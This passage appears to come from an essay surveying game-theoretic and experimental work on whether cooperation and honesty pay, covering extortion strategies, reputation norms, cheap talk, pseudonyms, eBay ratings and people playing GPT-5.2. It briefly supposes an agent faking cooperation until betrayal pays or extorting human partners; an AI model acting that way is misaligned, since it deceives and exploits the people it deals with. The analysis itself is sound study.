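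Suppose most players in a population use tit for tat. A few use suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies, and a few others use tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Against the suspicious players, tit for tat takes turns defecting forever and earns an expected 23.7 points at δ = 0.9. Tit for two tats doesn't retaliate against the first defection, so both sides cooperate from then on and it earns an expected 27. Tit for tat and tit for two tats earn the same against everyone else, so tit for two tats spreads. The general proof uses the same idea. Any established strategy responds badly to some odd behavior, and a newcomer can respond better to that behavior while matching the established strategy everywhere else.

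Even if competition makes a population fully cooperative, it may not stay that way. How long cooperation lasts depends on which new strategies appear and how often.

### Extortion and generosity

Until 2012 most theorists assumed that no simple strategy could force a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved otherwise. They showed that player X can choose her probabilities of cooperating, given only the previous round, so that the average scores of X and her partner Y always satisfy

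s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

whatever Y does. The number χ is the extortion factor. If it is 3, X's gain over mutual defection is three times Y's. Tit for tat is the fair case, with χ = 1.

With the usual payoffs, one strategy X can use to enforce a factor of 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after Y alone defected, 7/26 after X alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives X an average of 3.73 points a round and Y 1.91. Mutual defection would give Y only 1 point a round, so Y has a reason to give in. A longer memory doesn't help Y, because any pair of scores Y can produce with one can also be produced by a strategy that remembers only the previous round.

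Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of victim. One adjusts its behavior to raise its own score. In all their numerical experiments, such a player came to cooperate fully while X took the largest possible share. Agents that learn from reward are of this kind if they treat their partner as a fixed part of the environment. The other realizes that X could change her strategy, and can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. Refusing lowers both players' scores, and it achieves nothing if X has committed to her strategy and stopped paying attention.

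Extortioners do less well when they play each other. If both enforce a factor of 3, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so they end up with 1 point each. An extortioner that could recognize its own kind might avoid this, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that the advantage would be short-lived, since opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

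Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified strategies that do better. These use the same mathematics to guarantee the partner the smaller loss. If mutual cooperation breaks down, the scores satisfy

R − s_partner = k(R − s_self),

where k is between 0 and 1. At k = 0.6, the partner loses 0.6 points for every point the generous player loses. The equations of both kinds of strategy together fix what happens when a generous player with k = 0.6 meets an extortioner with a factor of 3. With the usual payoffs, the average scores per round are:

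| | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player earns** | 3 | 1.33 |
| **Extortioner earns** | 2 | 1 |

The extortioner outscores the generous player 2 to 1.33 whenever they meet. But against each type of partner, the generous player earns more than the extortioner does, so in a large population it earns more on average whatever the mix. In a population of two, the players meet only each other, so the extortioner wins.

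Stewart and Plotkin calculate that, in a population of N players where success only weakly affects who gets copied, selection cannot favor replacing a generous strategy of this type if k is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1). The minimum is 0.8 for three players and about 0.51 for a hundred. Generosity must therefore be limited, because a defector has to lose at least about half as much as the generous player does. In simulations, populations of 100 that started with extortion moved to generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, larger populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. Other strategies can still replace these by drift, but not because they earn more.

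All this assumes one population whose members play each other. If two separate populations interact, such as a host species and the microbes living in it, extortioners don't have to play other extortioners. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion does particularly well in this setting, and that it benefits the population that evolves more slowly, because the faster one gives in.

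People can also give in to an extortionate program. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer programs. The extortionate program outscored the generous one when the game was long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. The evolutionary result in favor of generosity therefore offers little reassurance about a program that deals with people and never plays against its own copies.

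### Reputation and the leading eight

Tit for tat and similar strategies are forms of direct reciprocity, which means treating partners according to how they treated you. Indirect reciprocity means treating them according to how they treated others, which a player learns through reputation. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak gave a simple condition under which each can lead to cooperation, assuming that helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b.

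- **Direct reciprocity** can resist defectors if δ > c/b.
- **Indirect reciprocity** can resist them if the probability of knowing another player's reputation exceeds c/b.

The first rule is the grim trigger threshold with these payoffs. The second can be derived from a population whose members help everyone except known defectors. Members earn b − c from each other, while a defector gives no help and receives b whenever its partner doesn't know its reputation. If r is the probability that the partner knows, defectors earn less when b(1 − r) < b − c, which simplifies to r > c/b. For example, if helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the recipient 3, members must know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time for defectors to earn less.

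The second rule relies on reputation to distinguish defectors from everyone else, but a simple score doesn't do that. If people count as good whenever they help and bad whenever they refuse, then refusing to help a defector damages one's own reputation. This discourages punishment, which benefits defectors. A workable norm has to take into account whom the person refused to help.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for norms that solve this problem. They considered rules in which everyone is either good or bad, and in which both the decision to help and the judgment that follows may depend on the reputations of helper and recipient. There are 4,096 such norms. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, sustain almost complete cooperation and resist every rare alternative. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under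 noise*, describe what they have in common:

- Good people help good people and stay good by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad.
- A good person may refuse to help a bad one and remain good.
- A bad person can become good again by helping a good one.

The eight differ on whether a good person who helps a bad one stays good, and on how two bad people should treat each other. Under Stern Judging, which is the strictest on the first question, helping a bad person makes the helper bad.

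Glynatsi and colleagues calculate how often judgments can be wrong before cooperation under such a norm becomes unstable, assuming everybody shares the same opinion of each person. Under Stern Judging, a good reputation is worth b in the long run. If a fraction μ of judgments are wrong, helping a good person raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ, so helping is the best choice when (1 − 2μ)b > c. If help is worth three times what the helper gives up (b = 3, c = 1), cooperation is stable even when nearly a third of judgments are wrong.

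If people instead form their own opinions, one misperception can cause several disagreements. Suppose everyone considers Ben bad except Carla, who misread something he did. Ana refuses to help Ben. Most people approve, but Carla now thinks Ana is bad. When Carla refuses to help Ana, the others conclude that Carla is bad. People now disagree about Ben, Ana and Carla, and each disagreement affects how they judge later events.

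Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, modeled this situation and found that most of the leading eight norms fail to evolve, and those that do evolve cannot sustain full cooperation. According to the thesis *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, small disagreements can grow until the population splits into subgroups. The thesis also found that generosity, which helps in direct reciprocity, fails for these more complex norms. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that judging others with a graded score instead of as simply good or bad can keep cooperation stable.

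The reply's second premise, that others can see past conduct, is therefore too weak, because observers also need to agree on what they saw. A shared record with occasional errors can support cooperation better than private impressions that are usually accurate.

### A player that infers motives

Tit for tat reacts to moves, and the leading eight react to labels. People also ask why someone acted as they did. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a strategy that does something similar, called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff, plus each other player's payoff multiplied by its current belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

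U_i = R_i + Σ_j R_j × B_ij.

Here R_i is player i's payoff and B_ij is the probability that i assigns to j being of the same type. If giving costs 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, the player gives when 3B_ij − 1 is positive, which means B_ij is above one third. This threshold is Nowak's ratio c/b, applied to a belief.

The Reciprocator starts with B = 0.5 and divides the remaining probability equally among the other types. Suppose these are selfish players and unconditional altruists, and that 5% of moves go wrong. If a stranger fails to give at the first opportunity, Bayes' rule lowers B to 0.09, because a selfish player would do this on purpose and the others only by accident, and the Reciprocator stops giving. If the stranger gives first and fails to give the next time, B is still 0.5, and cooperation continues. The Reciprocator thus becomes more tolerant of mistakes as it sees more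 evidence of goodwill, whereas generous tit for tat forgives at a fixed rate.

A refusal can also be justified, so a player has to consider what the other player believed at the time. If Bob refused to help Alice and Alice then refuses to help Bob, her refusal is only weak evidence of selfishness. Modeling what Alice thinks Bob thinks about Alice could go on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having players keep one set of beliefs for everything a group has observed together.

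They tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in evolving populations. They measured each strategy's average share of the population over the long run, because invaders that are no better than the established strategy can still set off cycles. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it competed against constant defection, constant cooperation, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift, an extortionate strategy, and Forgiver, which retaliates once and then returns to cooperation. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common strategy under nearly all conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down once more than 10% of moves went wrong, while the Bayesian Reciprocator remained dominant at two to three times that error rate. Constant defection still won when games were very short or errors were very frequent.

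The same strategy also worked in games whose payoffs and number of options changed every round. Against selfish and altruistic players, it became the most common type once pairs met for three or more rounds. It worked even when no pair met twice, if enough others observed each interaction. But it tolerated errors of action much better than errors of perception, which again raise the problem of private opinions. When every interaction was public, cooperation could survive over 20% of actions going wrong, but selfish players took over when observers misread 7.5% of actions.

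Two features of the design limit what the results show about cooperation in general. The player's initial beliefs include every type in the contest, so it never meets a kind of opponent it hasn't considered. It also cares only about players it takes to be like itself, a trait Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call parochial. They argue that nobody can fake its behavior without adopting it, and this is nearly true in their simulations because each player's motives stay fixed during play. But an agent that cooperated only for its own benefit could imitate the player until betrayal benefited it more.

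### What the models hold fixed

In all these models, the researcher sets the payoffs and the players cannot change them. Rapoport and colleagues cite a long series of simulated tournaments in which different payoffs produced different winners. The games of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues vary, but help always gives the recipient more than the giver loses. A real agent might be able to change the payoffs, for example by making its partner dependent on it before demanding a larger share.

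Tournament programs also have fixed identities, so they cannot leave a match and come back under another name, or enter a thousand copies of themselves to vouch for each other. The 176-strategy tournament also forbade players to inspect or manipulate their opponents. These rules let researchers compare strategies fairly, but they remove some of the most obvious ways to profit from cheating.

Most of the models give both players the same payoff table, so each can hurt the other equally. If one player is instead strong enough to earn 2.8 points a round after cooperation breaks down, and everything else stays the same, the continuation probability needed to deter that player from defecting rises from 0.5 to 0.91. If the player can earn 3 points or more without the other's cooperation, no continuation probability is high enough.

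## Models of communication and reputation: when telling the truth pays

Whether honesty benefits the speaker depends on how listeners interpret what they hear, which the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. Defecting in that game lowers the partner's score whatever the partner believes, but a lie does harm only if someone believes it, and people who expect lies stop listening.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk means messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and don't commit anyone to anything. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied in *Strategic Information Transmission* how much such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants a slightly different outcome.

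Suppose an adviser knows what share of a client's savings should go into a project, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The client wants to invest exactly that share, but the adviser wants the client to invest 0.1 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the share invested and the share they want. Exact honesty is not an equilibrium, because if the client took the adviser's number at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to it. The client would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add more, and so on.

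Honest advice can be an equilibrium if it is vaguer. Suppose the adviser says "low" when the right share is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The client responds with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right share is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers "low", and above it "high", so the adviser gains nothing by lying. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, as here, the sender reveals only which interval contains the truth.

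More intervals mean more information. If β is the adviser's bias, N intervals are possible in this example only if

2N(N − 1)β < 1.

A bias of 0.1 allows two intervals and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the message conveys no information.

The adviser also loses from this distrust. With these payoffs, both sides prefer more informative equilibria, and the adviser would do best, on average, by making a binding promise to tell the exact truth. Without such a promise, even a small bias makes the adviser's message less precise. Communication can also fail entirely, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the client ignores the adviser and the adviser has no reason to say anything informative.

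A little intrinsic honesty makes babbling less likely. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) describes versions of the model in which the sender is slightly averse to lying, or in which there is a small chance that the sender is always truthful and the receiver always trusting. If the sender also sends higher messages when the truth is higher, and the receiver takes higher actions after higher messages, only the most informative equilibrium survives in examples like this one. But a slight aversion to lying doesn't make communication more precise than it is in that equilibrium.

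Cheap talk also fails when every sender wants the same response. In an example from Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), sellers of good and bad products all want buyers to think their product is excellent, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. Comparisons can be more credible. In Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two products and wants only to sell one of them, no matter which. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller would gain nothing by lying about the order. Wolitzky cautions that this honesty may be fragile, because any small private reason to prefer selling one product, such as a higher commission, could determine what the seller says.

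### Making lies costly

A costly signal is a message that costs a liar more to send than an honest sender. *Giving and Receiving Advice* (Sobel, 2013) uses the standard example of a worker who pays for unproductive education to convince an employer of their ability. This works if education costs much more for workers with less ability. A seller can signal quality in the same way by promising a refund. Suppose a reputation for quality is worth 10 points a sale, and the seller promises to pay 30 if the product fails. If good products fail 10% of the time and bad ones 60%, the promise costs a good seller 3 points a sale on average and a bad seller 18. Only good sellers gain by making the promise, so buyers can believe it without knowing anything about the seller's character, provided someone enforces the refund.

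Proof works even better. Suppose each seller can prove that its product meets its true level of quality, but cannot fake proof of a higher level. The best seller provides proof. Buyers then expect less from the sellers who stay silent, so the best of those provides proof too. This continues until only the worst seller is left, with nothing to gain from providing proof.

A second informed adviser can sometimes replace proof. If the client responds to any disagreement with an action that both advisers dislike, neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. Wolitzky notes that such an action may not exist. The method also fails if the advisers can agree on a lie beforehand.

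### Truth as an investment

Without proof or costly signals, a listener can still consider what the speaker has said before. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can learn about those motives only from the other's past reliability. Reliable behavior builds credibility, and the trusted party may eventually benefit from exploiting it.

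In a two-question example, a client thinks there is a 60% chance that an adviser is a friend, who wants the client to do well, and a 40% chance that the adviser is an enemy, who gains whatever the client loses. The first question is worth 1 point and the second 10. The client gains the points by following true advice, loses them by following false advice, and gets nothing by ignoring the advice. After each answer, the client learns whether it was true.

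An enemy who lies on the first question gains 1 point but loses the client's trust. By telling the truth instead, the enemy loses 1 point but keeps that trust, then gains 10 by lying on the second question, for a total of 9. Friends and enemies therefore both answer the first question truthfully, so the answer is no evidence of a truthful disposition, and the client should still put the chance of a friend at 60%. In this example, the enemy tells the truth first whenever the second stake is more than twice the first.

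A more suspicious client learns only a little. Suppose the client initially thinks there is only a 30% chance that the adviser is a friend. If all enemies answered the first question truthfully, the client would ignore the second answer, and the enemies would have given up a point for nothing. In equilibrium, an enemy lies on the first question with probability 4/7. A truthful answer then raises the client's trust to 50%, just enough to make the second answer worth considering.

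Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that, in equilibrium, a party typically builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. People often protect themselves by starting with small stakes. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that this can be the best arrangement for both sides. In their model, one party repeatedly shares information with another who may be biased. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow, and the biased party often behaves well early on to keep receiving information. But this arrangement works by saving the largest stake for the end, when a biased party has no further reason to behave well.

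### How reputation sustains good conduct

The prospects are better when a player always has another opponent to face. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) models one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees everything she has done. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that she always follows the strategy she would most like to commit to. If she is patient enough, she earns at least nearly as much in every equilibrium as she would by making that commitment.

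In a simple reputation model, a seller delivers good or shoddy work while each customer places a large or small order. Customers place large orders if they think good work is at least 50% likely. They start with a 1% belief that the seller is unconditionally honest and will always deliver good work. Each time she delivers good work on a small order, Bayes' rule at least doubles that probability, because the customer thought good work was less than 50% likely. Six doublings raise it above 50%, so a seller who always delivers good work receives at most six small orders. If large orders earn her 10 points and small ones 2, she loses at most 48 points, out of the 1,000 she would expect from large orders alone with a discount factor of δ = 0.99.

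In this setting, the result is stronger than the folk theorem because it rules out equilibria in which a patient seller acts honestly and customers never trust her. The result weakens if customers can refuse to buy, because a seller without customers cannot show that she is honest.

The theorem applies to whatever conduct the player would most like to be known for, which need not be honest or kind. A firm might want a reputation for ruining every new competitor. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who plays only once defects regardless of the other player's reputation, so that player does best by committing to defect too.

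A dishonest sender might want to exaggerate only as often as it can while customers still follow its advice. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, found that concern for future credibility can match the benefits of a binding commitment only if the sender's best commitment is honest. Reputation therefore supports honesty better than it supports a controlled amount of lying.

### Why reputations wear away

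Suppose now that customers see only whether past buyers were satisfied, rather than exactly how the seller behaved, and that honest work satisfies 90% of buyers and shoddy work 60%. If customers think the seller is equally likely to be honest or a cheat, one complaint lowers the probability they give to honesty from 50% to 20%. If they start at 99%, it falls only to 96%. A seller with an excellent reputation therefore loses little from a single complaint and is more tempted to cheat.

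Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that when monitoring is imperfect, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behavior that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type. If a self-interested seller keeps cheating occasionally, the complaints eventually reveal the seller's type. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, because a patient player can earn most of the total payoff before the reputation disappears.

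Customers' continuing doubt about a seller can keep it honest. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm occasionally changes between competent and inept, as it might under new management. Customers can never be certain which kind of firm they face, so each result continues to affect its reputation. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard. Without such changes, hard work can't be sustained in an equilibrium where effort depends only on current reputation, because a firm with a nearly perfect reputation can safely stop trying.

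A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of evidence customers get. In a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, also in Wolitzky's lecture, customers learn about a firm either from breakthroughs that prove high quality or from breakdowns that prove low quality. With breakthroughs, firms with poor reputations invest while those with good ones slack off. With breakdowns, well-regarded firms keep investing because they have the most to lose, while firms with poor reputations give up. Proof of a lie resembles a breakdown, and it can ruin a reputation that would survive a few ambiguous complaints.

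A shorter record of a seller's behavior can be better for customers. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2024) considers customers who see only how often a seller took each action in the last K rounds. Under certain assumptions about payoffs, a patient seller can secure nearly the full value of commitment even if K is 1. But customers are guaranteed nearly their best possible outcome only when K is below a certain limit.

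### When honest advisers lie to look good

Reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied an adviser who wants exactly what the client wants but whom the client suspects of bias. In one of his examples, a financial adviser may be trying to get rid of surplus stock in a risky asset. A biased adviser always says "buy". Suppose an honest adviser's information is right 90% of the time and the client initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased.

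If honest advisers report what they know, "don't buy" proves that an adviser is honest. "Buy" lowers the client's trust even if the asset does well, because biased advisers say it more often. Trust falls from 50% to 47% if the asset does well and to 9% if it does badly. Lower trust makes the adviser less able to help later. When the client is 90% sure that an adviser is honest, "buy" raises the estimated chance that an asset is good from 50% to 83%, but at 50% trust it raises the estimate only to 63%. An honest adviser who expects more important questions later may therefore say "don't buy" about a good asset.

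But if honest advisers avoid saying "buy", saying it becomes even more suspicious, and biased advisers start avoiding it too. Morris proves that if the honest adviser cares enough about the future, the advice conveys no information. Reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps clients identify them. Any of these effects can be the largest, so Morris doesn't conclude that reputation does more harm than good.

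*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) gives a more extreme example, in which a mechanic serves a series of motorists. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, and an honest one wants to make the right repair. Motorists see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether they were right. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 point to both the motorist and an honest mechanic, and the wrong one is worth −2 points to each.

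If motorists stop hiring a mechanic after 100 engine replacements in a row, an honest mechanic who has made 99 has a reason not to replace the next engine, even when the car needs it. Replacing it earns 1 point but ends the business. A useless tune-up loses 2 points but proves that the mechanic isn't the bad kind, which secures 1 point in every later round. The tune-up is better when δ is above 0.75. Motorists can work this out, so they refuse to hire the mechanic after 99 replacements. The same problem then arises after 98, and so on back to the first customer, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even if motorists are almost certain that the mechanic is honest.

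That result assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without it, some business is possible, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches 1, so patience makes the outcome worse. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid these losses if they all have long-term goals, since a motorist who will need repairs again has a reason to find out whether a mechanic is honest.

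### What a good name is worth

When customers do judge sellers by whether they cheat, the incentive to be honest is easy to calculate. Suppose a seller earns 10 points a round and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Business after the current round is then worth 90 points. If the detection probability q is 0.2 and customers leave for good when they discover a cheat, a seller who cheats once loses 18 points of future business on average, so cheating is profitable only if it gains more than 18 points.

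Now suppose the seller can start again under a new name but loses 20 points in present value by doing so. Being exposed then loses the seller 20 points instead of 90, and the expected loss from one lie falls to 4. A lie that gains 5 points becomes profitable, although customers are as likely as before to discover it.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined what happens when new names are free. Their players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma and can see each name's full history. If names are permanent, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing only the names that broke the rules in the previous round. If names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Players could deter this by all defecting permanently after any defection, but then a single mistake would end cooperation, as it would under a contagion strategy.

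A more robust solution is to make newcomers pay dues, meaning that they cooperate while established players sometimes defect against them. Players then have a reason to keep an old name with a good record. Friedman and Resnick cite online card traders who made the person without a reputation send their card first. If a tenth of players leave and are replaced each round, the population earns about 5% less under this system than it would under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. Honest newcomers bear much of this loss because nobody can distinguish them from cheats returning under new names.

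In the seller example, a new name would have to cost 50 points to deter a lie that gains 10. If newcomers paid by giving up profits, they would have to trade for eight rounds without earning anything, and the average business lasts only ten rounds.

Entry fees could replace dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest people with less money. Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted intermediary give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. Cryptography would let the intermediary certify the pseudonym without learning what it was. People could still use ordinary names, but others would distrust those who did, so anyone who wanted to be trusted would have a reason to use the permanent pseudonym. This could sustain nearly full cooperation without revealing anyone's real identity.

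Even a permanent name may not sustain cooperation if its owner can erase parts of the record. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied randomly matched players who can erase signals from their own records. If one action is best for a player whatever the partner does, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently long-lived players choose it almost all the time in every equilibrium. Players who can erase bad signals never have to accept a worse record, so the only way to reward cooperation is to improve their records, and a record's value cannot keep rising forever.

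The seller's calculation can be written as a general condition. If g is the gain from a lie, V is the value of future business and F is the full cost of a new identity, honesty pays when

g ≤ q × (the smaller of V and F).

Honesty is in a speaker's interest only if listeners can check what they hear, the record stays with the speaker, and no single lie gains more than the record is worth. The last condition is the hardest to guarantee, because the value of the record (V) depends on ordinary business, while the gain from a lie (g) can be exceptionally large on one occasion. If the record is worth 90 points of future business, a speaker who can gain 100 points by lying comes out ahead even if exposure is certain.

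## People in laboratory games and rated markets

Human society is the main precedent for the claim that honesty and cooperation benefit those who practice them. People meet repeatedly, remember and talk, and most of them deal fairly most of the time. We can't tell from everyday life whether they do so because it benefits them, so economists have had people play repeated games for money, in which the experimenter sets the payoffs and the probability of another round.

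### Games with no known end

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled raw data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. In the repeated versions, each person played one partner until chance ended the match, then started again with another. The table gives the paper's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a match. The payoffs are equivalent to the usual ones with T lowered from 5 to 4.

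| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First match** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh match** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth match** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners in repeated games hardly respond to how long the game is expected to last. With experience, people learn to cooperate when they expect a long game and to defect when they expect a short one. This is good evidence that learning from results can either increase or reduce cooperation.

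Meeting the theoretical threshold doesn't ensure cooperation. In the seventh match, only 49% of people opened by cooperating where δ was high enough to sustain mutual cooperation, compared with 14% where it was too low.

One reason is that the threshold assumes a partner who plays grim trigger, and real players can't be sure of that. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.75, a grim trigger player expects 12 points against another grim trigger player and 3 against a constant defector. A constant defector expects 8 and 4 against the same two opponents. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the partner plays grim trigger is at least 20%. The required chance is 50% at δ = 0.6 and about 6% at δ = 0.9, the same share that tit for tat needed to spread through a population of defectors.

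This required belief depends on S, the payoff for being betrayed, which does not affect the grim trigger threshold. One experiment used δ = 0.75 and payoffs equivalent to the usual ones, except that a betrayed player lost 15 points instead of getting 0. The threshold was still 0.5, but a player now had to be 80% sure that the partner would cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. By the seventh match, at most 5% of people opened by cooperating. In another experiment, where a belief of 5% was enough, 86% opened by cooperating.

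Between these extremes, the required belief predicts cooperation imperfectly. Where it was below one half, 63% of people cooperated in the first round of the fifteenth match, compared with 20% elsewhere. But in one experiment where the required belief was 35%, only about a third of people cooperated.

Luck also affects how much people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to start a match by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if their previous match had lasted 15 rounds rather than 5. A few early encounters could therefore lead similar groups to form different habits.

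Three strategies accounted for most of people's choices in 15 of 17 experimental conditions: always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat. Win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in evolutionary simulations, was never common among people.

### Games with a known end

Backward induction predicts defection from the start when everyone knows which round is last. In some experiments, players defected earlier as they gained experience, but Andreoni and Miller found that they defected later.

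Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that both patterns can come from the same process. Students played 20 or 30 matches, each against a new partner, and knew whether a match would last four or eight rounds. Some played with mild payoffs and others with harsh ones, under which a player gained more by betraying a partner and lost more by being betrayed.

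In the mild eight-round game, the share of players who opened with cooperation rose to almost 90%, while cooperation in the last round nearly disappeared. Beginners switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they learned to cooperate up to a planned round and defect from then on. This removed many early defections, so the average first defection came later. But among pairs who had started by cooperating, the first defection came earlier over time. The most common round for it moved about one round earlier every ten matches, so cooperation unraveled from the end, as backward induction predicts, but slowly.

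Cooperation was much rarer in the harsh four-round game, where only about 20% of players opened with it after the first few matches. Rates in the harsh eight-round game and the mild four-round game were in between, mostly from 40% to 60%. Embrey and colleagues had chosen the payoffs so that these two games required the same confidence in one's partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. The similar results suggest that longer games encourage cooperation because players have more to gain from it, and that the difficulty of reasoning back through more rounds matters little.

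They then fitted a learning model to each player and simulated 1,000 matches. In the mild eight-round game, more than 80% of simulated players still cooperated in the first round, although the rate was slowly falling. In the other three games, cooperation soon dropped below 10%. Removing the most cooperative players from the simulations made only a limited difference, so the doubt about a partner's type that Kreps and colleagues described is probably not the main reason cooperation lasts.

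Slow learning seems to protect it more. Few people face the same situation a thousand times, but an AI agent can in training, so it may finish learning when people would not.

### Reputation among strangers

Reputation also increases cooperation in the laboratory, though less than repeated dealing does. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment by Bolton and colleagues in which a buyer decides whether to send money and the seller then decides whether to ship. A selfish seller who will never meet the buyer again keeps the money, so a sensible buyer sends none. Buyers trusted more and sellers were more trustworthy when strangers could see each other's past conduct. Trust and trustworthiness were higher still when the same two people dealt with each other repeatedly.

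The experimenter kept that record accurately, but in an online market the record comes from customers. Resnick and colleagues tested what such a record is worth on eBay. Their co-author John Swanson, a postcard dealer, had an account with a net score above 2,000 and a single complaint. He opened seven new accounts and prepared pairs of similar lots, then used a random device to choose which lot of each pair to sell under his established name. He gave every buyer the same service.

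Over 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 18%). At 8.1%, the premium on about twelve sales equals the price of one lot. Taking a buyer's money and shipping nothing would therefore be foolish for a seller who expects to make hundreds more sales, but a seller who plans to leave after five has little to lose by it.

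Complaints had less effect than theory requires. In a second experiment with 35 pairs of lots, new accounts with one or two complaints earned no less than those with none, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. An earlier study of collectible coins found that a third complaint lowered prices by 11%, but the sellers it compared may also have differed in other ways. Complaints did predict trouble in later sales. In eBay's own records, the rate of trouble was 0.7% for sellers with 5 to 20 good ratings and no bad or neutral ones, and 2.5% for similar sellers with exactly one such rating.

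Ratings were also almost uniformly good, with sellers receiving a negative one only 1% of the time. Good service may explain much of this, but not necessarily all. Resnick and colleagues compare praise after a satisfactory sale to an everyday thank-you, and a buyer who also sells might give praise in the hope of getting some back. If nearly every seller has a nearly perfect score, buyers can't easily use it to tell careful sellers from careless ones.

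People can also fake ratings. To create the complaints for their second experiment, the researchers used invented buyers with no history to buy items from their own new seller accounts and report that the goods were not as described. A dishonest seller could use invented buyers to post praise in the same way, which would make it easier to start again under a new name after ruining the old one.

### People playing with machines

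People have often cooperated less with machines than with other people, a gap that researchers call the machine penalty. Two experiments published in 2026 found that language models can close this gap under some conditions.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with δ = 0.8. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew it, while one group played against other people. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One conversation before each match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point.

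The 49% is surprisingly low, because the AI opened with cooperation in nearly every match and then behaved much like tit for tat. With the payoffs used (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0), a player facing tit for tat can expect 150 points from always cooperating and 105 from always defecting. Even so, constant defection best described the play of 40% of the people who could not chat. When cooperation broke down in this condition, the person had almost always defected first.

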